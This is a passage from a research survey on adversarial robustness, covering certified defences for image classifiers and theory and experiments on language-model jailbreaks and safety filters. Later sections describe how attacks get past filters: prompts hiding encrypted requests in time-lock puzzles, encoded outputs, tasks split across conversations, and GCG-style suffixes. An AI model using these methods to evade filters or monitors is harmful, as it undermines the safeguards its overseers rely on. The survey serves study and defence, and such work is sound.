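| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
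| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At equal size and without synthetic images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Unless it also trains on synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt overfits the 50,000 real ones and does worse than the small one at radii 72/255 and 108/255. Synthetic data again matters more than design. It adds 7.7 points to BRONet at 36/255, whereas the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 3.4 points when both use it.

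On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for 36/255 and for 1, so each certified score has its own clean accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean (36/255 model) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius 1 model) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
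| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The eight-point gain at a radius of 1 is over LiResNet, a much smaller network from 2023, because BRONet has no score at that radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without synthetic images but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with them. LipNeXt used about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet to get this lead, but it trains efficiently for its size. One pass through the training set took 17.8 minutes on eight H100 chips, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

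Certified accuracy was still rising at the largest size. Going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. The trend is clearer in smaller experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In 32-layer networks, each doubling of the parameters through added width, from 64 million to one billion, raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points at a radius of 1, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers, and going to 128 slightly lowered certified accuracy.

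### Lipschitz networks compared with smoothing

The two kinds of certificate can be compared directly on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Smoothing papers rarely report results at 36/255, but a certificate at 0.5 also covers every smaller change, so a score at 0.5 is a lower bound on the score at 36/255.

| Method | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 | Chance of a false certificate | Network runs per image |
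|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 22.4% | none, if L is correct | one |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | at least 49% | 37% | up to 1 in 1,000 | thousands |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | at least 77.2% | 63.2% | up to 1 in 1,000 | thousands |

Smoothing is far ahead on accuracy. Part of DiffSmooth's lead comes from using a classifier trained on a larger image collection. The extra training data doesn't explain the 2019 smoothing result, which beats LipNeXt by about 15 points at a radius of 1 with a much smaller network. Making LipNeXt larger is also unlikely to close the gap. At 1.3 points per doubling in size, it would need more than 30 further doublings to match DiffSmooth. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42 and DiffSmooth certifies 65.6% at 0.5.

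LipNeXt's advantage over smoothing is speed. Smoothing usually takes seconds or minutes to certify one ImageNet image. A Lipschitz network produces a certificate along with each prediction, so it could be used in a system that has to respond immediately.

Hu and colleagues also argue that smoothing's small chance of error makes it unsuitable for security-critical uses. This objection is weaker, because making that chance far smaller reduces the radius only slightly.

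A deterministic certificate can also be wrong if the value of L is wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that the usual method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. They also describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though too many of the images had adversarial examples within that distance for the score to be correct.

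LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding may leave its matrices slightly non-orthogonal. If each of its 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz constant would be about 1.03 and every reported radius would be about 3% too large. A strict guarantee shouldn't contain even this small an error. Measuring the constants of the finished matrices in high precision would show whether it does.

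Certified ℓ2 robustness has continued to improve. The best Lipschitz networks certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in 2021 and certify 81.7% now, and their ImageNet scores keep rising with network size. But the progress since 2023 has come from Lipschitz networks, which are less accurate than randomized smoothing. The most dependable smoothing results on ImageNet are still DiffSmooth's.

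### Interval bounds for ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ limit gives each number in the image its own range. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that a layer computes Wx + b, and that its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r. Its outputs then have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is the matrix with every entry made positive. If x and y each have a half-width of 0.1, then 2x − 3y has a half-width of 0.5. An activation such as ReLU acts on the two ends of each range. At the last layer, every class has a range of possible scores. If "cat" lies between 1.2 and 2.0 and every other class stays below 1.1, no permitted change can alter the answer.

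Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little computation, but its bounds are loose because it treats each neuron's range as independent of the others. If two neurons both copy the same value between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so IBP can prove almost nothing about an ordinary network. Developers therefore use the bounds during training, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss for the worst scores that the ranges allow. This also narrows the ranges.

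Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the attack may miss the worst change. IBP training minimises an upper bound. Recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of both losses, and SABR (2023) computes the ranges only for a small box around an attacked image. Training with tighter bounds, which take more computation, has generally worked less well, apparently because it makes the loss harder to minimise.

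After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove robustness for each test image. It splits the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches a time limit, usually 1,000 seconds. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), verifying one set of MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

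### The ℓ∞ record at 8/255

Around 2020, IBP-trained networks certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compare the current methods. Their own method, AD-CERT, trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while also minimising the IBP loss.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
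|---|---|---|
| IBP alone, retuned | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet (2022) | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with synthetic images (2023) | 54.75% | 41.78% |

Once researchers had tuned the oldest method properly, the newer IBP methods improved on its certified accuracy by at most 0.56 points, or 56 of the 10,000 test images, though they raised clean accuracy by several points. Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned four methods with an automated search, and they concluded that progress at larger perturbation limits had stalled. They also criticised the field's habit of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every case, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

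SortNet is a Lipschitz network built for ℓ∞, where the certified radius is M/(2L) because both scores can move by the full amount at once. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why standard networks do badly here. To keep L at 1, the absolute weights of each neuron must add up to at most 1. If a neuron has to detect whether any of d inputs is switched on and treats them all alike, each input gets a weight of 1/d, so switching one on moves the output by only 1/d. The paper proves that no standard network with L = 1 can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on such tasks, even though a radius of 1/2 is possible. Taking the maximum of the inputs solves the problem, because the output then moves by 1. SortNet's neurons therefore sort their inputs and give the largest the most weight.

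Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, reached 41.78% by adding ten million synthetic images to SortNet's training and removing dropout, which randomly switches off neurons to prevent overfitting. The June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues lists no higher result, and for SortNet it gives only the original 40.39%.

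The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same limit, 32 points more than SortNet's best certified score. Loose proofs explain little of that difference, at least for AD-CERT. Its network scores 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, so the verifier certifies nearly every image that the attack cannot break. The adversarially trained network that it imitates has the same seven-layer design and scores 41.99% under AutoAttack. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy under attack by about five points, and the other 32 points between that small network and the leaderboard model come from differences in size, data and training. But the imitated network is almost impossible to certify. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images that Melis and colleagues tried.

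Certified ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255 has stalled. IBP methods have barely improved once tuning is taken into account, and the overall record is three years old. There has been more progress at smaller limits. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best certified accuracy is 65.08%, compared with 55.99% for retuned IBP. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it is 28.19%, compared with 19.82%. LipNeXt's ℓ2 certificates at 108/255 also cover ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, and its certified accuracy of 55.8% is within ten points of the best method designed for ℓ∞.

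Increasing network size helped LipNeXt, but nobody has yet tested whether it would also help at 8/255. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged their ℓ2 networks and certified more images, but they left SortNet at its original size. SortNet consists largely of fully connected layers, whose computation grows with the square of their width, and larger versions required too much compute to train.

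## Mathematical results on the limits of robustness

A certificate is a proof about one network and one image. Other theorems cover whole classes of models, including every model that anyone could train on a given kind of data. Each theorem holds in a precise setting, and most of the disagreement is about how closely real images and language models fit it.

### Robust learning can need more data

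In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple classification problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding Gaussian noise to a centre, which is θ for one class and −θ for the other. The numbers in θ have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each number has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). For an input the size of a CIFAR image, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the noise in any single number can be much larger than the signal.

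Leaving out constant factors, they proved three things:

- One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for 99% accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with limit ε, provided that ε is at most 1/4.
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method does noticeably better under attack than guessing.

Ordinary learning is easy because the small errors in the d numbers mostly cancel when the classifier adds them up, but an attacker's changes accumulate, as in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues.

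The proof of the third result considers a learner that has seen only a few examples. Its best estimate of θ, call it z, has only small entries, because the noise hides most of the signal. As far as the learner can tell, new examples come from two identical clouds, one for each class, centred on z and −z. If every entry of z is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from examples in the first class and add it to examples in the second. The two clouds then coincide, and no rule can separate them. More examples make the entries of z larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel them.

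How much more data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and noise flips some of them. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

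The theorem assumes data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, which real photographs don't follow, so it doesn't give the number of images CIFAR-10 needs. But its main prediction, that robustness requires more data, has held up well. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, yet its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. Since then, most of the improvement in robustness on CIFAR-10 has come from adding training images.

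Synthetic images complicate this explanation. The lower bound applies to any learning method, including one that first trains an image generator on the real examples. If the generators were trained only on the original 50,000 images, they can't have added information, so they must have helped networks use information in those images that earlier training had missed.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

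Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which each lean slightly towards the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is over 99% accurate. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by twice its lean makes them all lean towards the wrong class.

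Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must classify at least 400 of these 500 correctly by following the weak features over the strong one. An attacker then reverses the weak features of the other 9,500 examples, making them look just like the original 500. The classifier again follows the weak features, which are now misleading, so it is usually wrong and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

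In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack.

One objection is that this attack may change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) points out that some of the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its stricter definition. If the strong feature was already misleading and the attacker also reverses the weak ones, all the evidence favours the other class, and the classifier should change its answer.

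Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied by measuring the distances between real images. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 54 of the 255 levels. The usual attacker can change each pixel value by at most eight levels. They found similar gaps in three other datasets, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

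They also proved that such gaps make perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier picks the class containing the image closest to its input. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

Constructing this classifier requires every possible image of each class, whereas a real one is trained on only a sample. The theorem therefore shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that training on 50,000 images can produce it. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also found that poor generalisation was the practical problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93% accuracy on attacked training images but 44% on attacked test images. Adding dropout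 to another training method raised its robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering clean accuracy.

Later results favour the reply, since the most robust models on the leaderboards lose less clean accuracy than the others. An unavoidable trade-off may still exist at accuracies close to 100%, but it isn't what limits current models. However, the separation theorem's perfect classifier would, oddly, keep the original label even on attacked images that no longer match it.

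### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of a model that fits its training data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the data, N the number of parameters and L the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

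L ≥ √(nd / N)

About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but keeping L near 1 takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on nearly all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match noisy labels of +1 and −1. For one fixed function, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with N parameters contains roughly e^N meaningfully different functions. For there to be a fair chance that at least one of them matches all the labels, N must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

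Bubeck and Sellke then made an estimate for ImageNet that they called highly speculative. They took 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each and guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

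The estimate depends heavily on the guessed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters. Most robust ImageNet models were trained on the standard 1.3 million images, which reduces any such estimate by a factor of about eleven.

A more basic problem is that the theorem applies to models that partly memorise noisy labels. AdvXL, the billion-parameter ImageNet model, saw each of its 1.3 billion web images only about four times in its main training stage and did not need to memorise them. The formula requires a larger model as the number of training images grows, but in practice more images made models of a fixed size more robust. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the requirement.

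Size is also necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a huge network can satisfy the formula and still fail under attack. Later work has changed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that about n parameters may be enough for some data without isoperimetry. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended results of this type from squared error to common classification losses.

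### Smoothing in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing gives an ℓ2 certificate, and converting it to ℓ∞ divides the radius by √d. Perhaps a different kind of noise could avoid this loss. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that it can't if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the d numbers. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most

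σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂)

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all d numbers and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Independent noise changes the total by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every number by ε raises the total by εd, so an ε of order σ/√d is enough to change the answer.

For an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.3/255, while Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255. Even the best noise of this kind would therefore certify less than the leaderboard's limit of 4/255.

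Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a broader result that also covers noise whose distribution varies with the image. If a method uses only the vote shares, its ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. They assume that any two images at ℓ∞ distance 1 or more are still distinguishable after the noise is added. They call this assumption mild, but changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 is enough to put two images that far apart, and a useful classifier doesn't need to detect that change.

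The assumption matters because Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius would not shrink. That much noise would hide single pixels but perhaps not whole objects. Experiments would have to show whether real classifiers could cope with it.

Methods that use more than vote shares can also escape the limit. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes earlier work that got larger radii by using information about how the votes change near the image. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention one such method that takes 100 times as long. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names sampling from two noise distributions as a possible remedy, but reports little work on the problem. These theorems limit only what smoothing can prove, not how robust a network can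 be.

### Whether the image theorems explain the plateau

None of these theorems predicts a robust accuracy such as 73.71%, or the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted. The data theorem comes closest because it explains why extra images helped so much. But in its setting, enough data brings the error close to zero, whereas the fitted ceiling remains even with unlimited images.

The parameter theorem doesn't explain the plateau on CIFAR-10 well. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million, or less if the dimension is reduced. The early-2023 record model had more parameters than that, and a network with about half that number later beat it. The theorem's unspecified constants leave some room for doubt, but model size doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. The slow returns from scaling explain the plateau better than any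 impossibility result.

### Eliciting behaviour that a model rarely shows

For language models, the best-known limit comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the initial weight of the bad part, which alignment training may have made tiny. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If its sentences are more typical of the bad part, each one multiplies the odds of that part by about e^β on average, where β measures how different the two parts are. Wolf and colleagues proved that there is always a prompt of at most

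(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/t) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour within t of the bad part's.

The length of the attacker's prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and t is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would add only about 1.4 sentences. A fixed prompt that tells the model to behave well lengthens the attacker's prompt by an amount proportional to the fixed prompt's length, but doesn't prevent the attack.

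The theorem applies only if the bad part stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. These conditions are left out when the result is summarised, as it often is, as saying that some prompt can elicit any behaviour that has non-zero probability. For example, if a model produces a harmful sentence at random one time in a billion, whatever the user writes, the behaviour has non-zero probability but no prompt makes it more likely.

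Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They couldn't extract the bad part of the model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly instead. Prompts of about three sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour, close to what the theory predicted. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the tests concerned agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and expressing an opinion is much easier than giving correct help with a difficult and dangerous task.

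The theorem also doesn't show how an outsider would find the prompt, and it covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that screen a language model's prompts. A developer would normally want such a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

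The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover after a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver must square a number many times in a row, modulo the product of two secret primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

Writing an innocent prompt involves random choices between words. The attacker replaces the random bits behind these choices with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, which also look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden request.

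This depends on a standard but unproved assumption that such puzzles exist. More importantly, Ball and colleagues built the model specifically to decode these prompts, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no filter that uses little compute can protect every possible model, but it leaves open whether ordinary chatbots respond to such prompts. Their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is therefore too strong for products in general, although it is a serious warning for anyone who filters a model that someone else may have tampered with.

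Two further theorems cover filters with more computing time, but they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has its own key pair. Another theorem covers output filters and assumes that the harm can be recognised only by solving a puzzle. That assumption might fit a subtly damaging business plan, but not readable instructions for a weapon. None of the results applies to a monitor that reads the model's internal activations.

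### Encoded answers and harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made three arguments against filters that judge the meaning of text. The first uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. No filter can therefore reliably recognise every harmful program. As they acknowledge, the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners are also still useful despite facing the same difficulty.

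The second argument applies when a model can encode its answers with any reversible transformation and the user may know how to decode them. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that checks only the output must forbid everything or allow everything. The proof doesn't cover filters that also check the prompt, which is possible in practice. A filter can also block text that looks encoded, with little inconvenience to most users.

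The limit described in the third argument is the hardest to overcome with a better filter. A user who knows how the parts of a forbidden result fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation. Each answer is acceptable by itself, so even a filter that classified each conversation perfectly would allow it.

But the user must already know how to divide the task and combine the answers, or learn how from the model. If the parts are also in textbooks, the model may have added little. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users. Monitoring could link requests from one account, but an attacker with several accounts would be harder to notice.

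### Certificates for text

Certificates are possible for language models if the attacker's options are limited enough. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the original or any shortened version.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to k tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions omits exactly the added tokens, so the filter checks the original request and rejects it. The filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests is therefore a certified accuracy for the method on requests disguised in this way.

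It covers three kinds of attack, which require very different amounts of computation. The counts below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

The method is practical against scattered tokens only if the attacker can add very few. Extra checks also cause more false alarms, since any one of them can reject a safe prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 1,811 would reject 84%. Real checks on similar texts aren't independent, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports lower accuracy on safe prompts as the number of erased tokens grows.

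The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it, puts it in a fictional setting, encodes it or splits it across conversations, because deleting tokens in these cases doesn't recover a request that the filter is known to recognise. Like ε for images, the limit on added tokens makes a proof possible by excluding most of what a real attacker would try.

### Whether practical resistance is still possible

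These theorems show that no low-compute prompt filter is safe for every conceivable model, and that no system that judges each conversation separately can stop a user from combining harmless answers from several. Neither result implies that a particular chatbot must give detailed help with a dangerous task to someone who lacks the expertise.

Developers can also resist jailbreaks in practice without a perfect guarantee, by making them slow and expensive to find, limiting the length of prompts, suspending accounts after repeated attempts and fixing weaknesses as they come to light. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is the most worrying for a model with no other safeguards, because the prompts it requires are so short. But none of these results gives a minimum success rate or a maximum cost for attacks on a model with classifiers around it, which only experiments can measure.

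## Laboratory experiments on language-model jailbreaks

Most controlled experiments on jailbreaks use models that researchers can run on their own computers, which lets the researchers repeat an attack and change one factor at a time. In these experiments, increasing model size alone has done little to stop jailbreaks. Adversarial training has helped more, mainly against attacks similar to the one used in training. Longer reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule under attack, but there is much less evidence that it helps the model recognise a disguised harmful request.

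### Gradient attacks on text

In 2023, researchers adapted gradient attacks on image classifiers to chatbots. The best-known attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a short string of tokens to a forbidden request and repeatedly changes them to make the chatbot more likely to comply. HotFlip had used gradients to change text in 2017, but only against classifiers.

Searching for an attack is much harder in text than in images. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes well, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the gradient is only a rough guide. The attacker has to run the model on many candidates to see which ones help. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) put the time to make a single GCG attack on a seven-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on an A100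 chip.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of search as close to random and notes that human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do. An agreeable opening is also only a proxy for harm, since the model may go on to give no forbidden help. If PGD fails on an ordinary adversarially trained image classifier, that is fairly good evidence of robustness, but GCG's failure on a chatbot is much weaker evidence because a person might still find a prompt that works.

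Researchers also use attacks that need no gradients. Some put the request into a ready-made template, such as a role-play. Others use a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and still others fill a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

### Counting a success

HarmBench was an attempt to standardise how researchers decide whether a chatbot's answer provides the harmful help requested. It has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. Its attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that produce the requested behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tried 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked well on all of them, but every model was vulnerable to at least one.

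Earlier studies had often searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success, so even a vague or nonsensical answer counted as a jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens the model wrote could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a language model, Llama 2 13B, to judge the answers.

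Their judge counts a clear attempt at the forbidden task as a success even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code that doesn't run. This is a sensible way to measure refusals, but it can overstate how much an attacker gains. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests that it overstates the gain more for difficult tasks, because jailbroken models tended to lose more accuracy on benchmarks that need more reasoning. But the paper used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and format.

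According to Rando and colleagues, many automatic judges still classify any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A judge's error rate depends on the answers it is tested on. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority view most often, on 88% of the answers.

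*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automatic judges. Attacks on four open-weight models produced 6,642 answers that an automatic judge marked as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). (One sentence in the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the label distribution it describes fits only this reading.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance.

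The two results are compatible. Answers that one judge has already flagged are hard to judge because they include few plain refusals, so the other judges would probably do better on a full set of answers. But the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in a reported attack success rate.

A judge's false alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. If an attacker samples up to 10,000 answers per request and counts any flagged answer as a success, the judge will eventually flag a harmless one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a sampling attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. Success rates from studies with different judges therefore can't show whether models have improved. Comparisons within one study are more reliable but still imperfect, because a judge's errors also vary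 from model to model.

### Size and adversarial training in text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided most of the judging problem by turning language models into classifiers. They used ten models from Pythia, an older family whose training is fully public, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used models from the more capable Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

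The experiments used six classification tasks. Two were ordinary tasks, detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Two used human preferences about which chatbot answers are helpful or harmless. The last two used simple rules to determine whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

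Howe and colleagues used three attacks, each of which added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the input. The attacks were randomly chosen tokens, GCG, and BEAST, which builds its string token by token without gradients. An attack counted as successful only if the model was right before it and wrong after it. This keeps a small model's ordinary mistakes out of the comparison.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference to Pythia's robustness. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

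Each Qwen2.5 chat model resisted attacks on its refusals better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the classifiers had not received.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text mostly stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

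Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example takes more to process. They kept any advantage they started with but did not increase it.

The training gave less protection against attacks that differed more from GCG, the attack used in training. It protected models of all sizes against BEAST. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, which is far short of the resistance to unforeseen attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted in 2021.

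For each model size, Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 at every size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the adversarial training would increase the computation an attacker needs by only about 41% (a factor of 2^0.5).

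The curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested and assumes that the defender has trained against the attack. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack was new.

### Size and training in chat models

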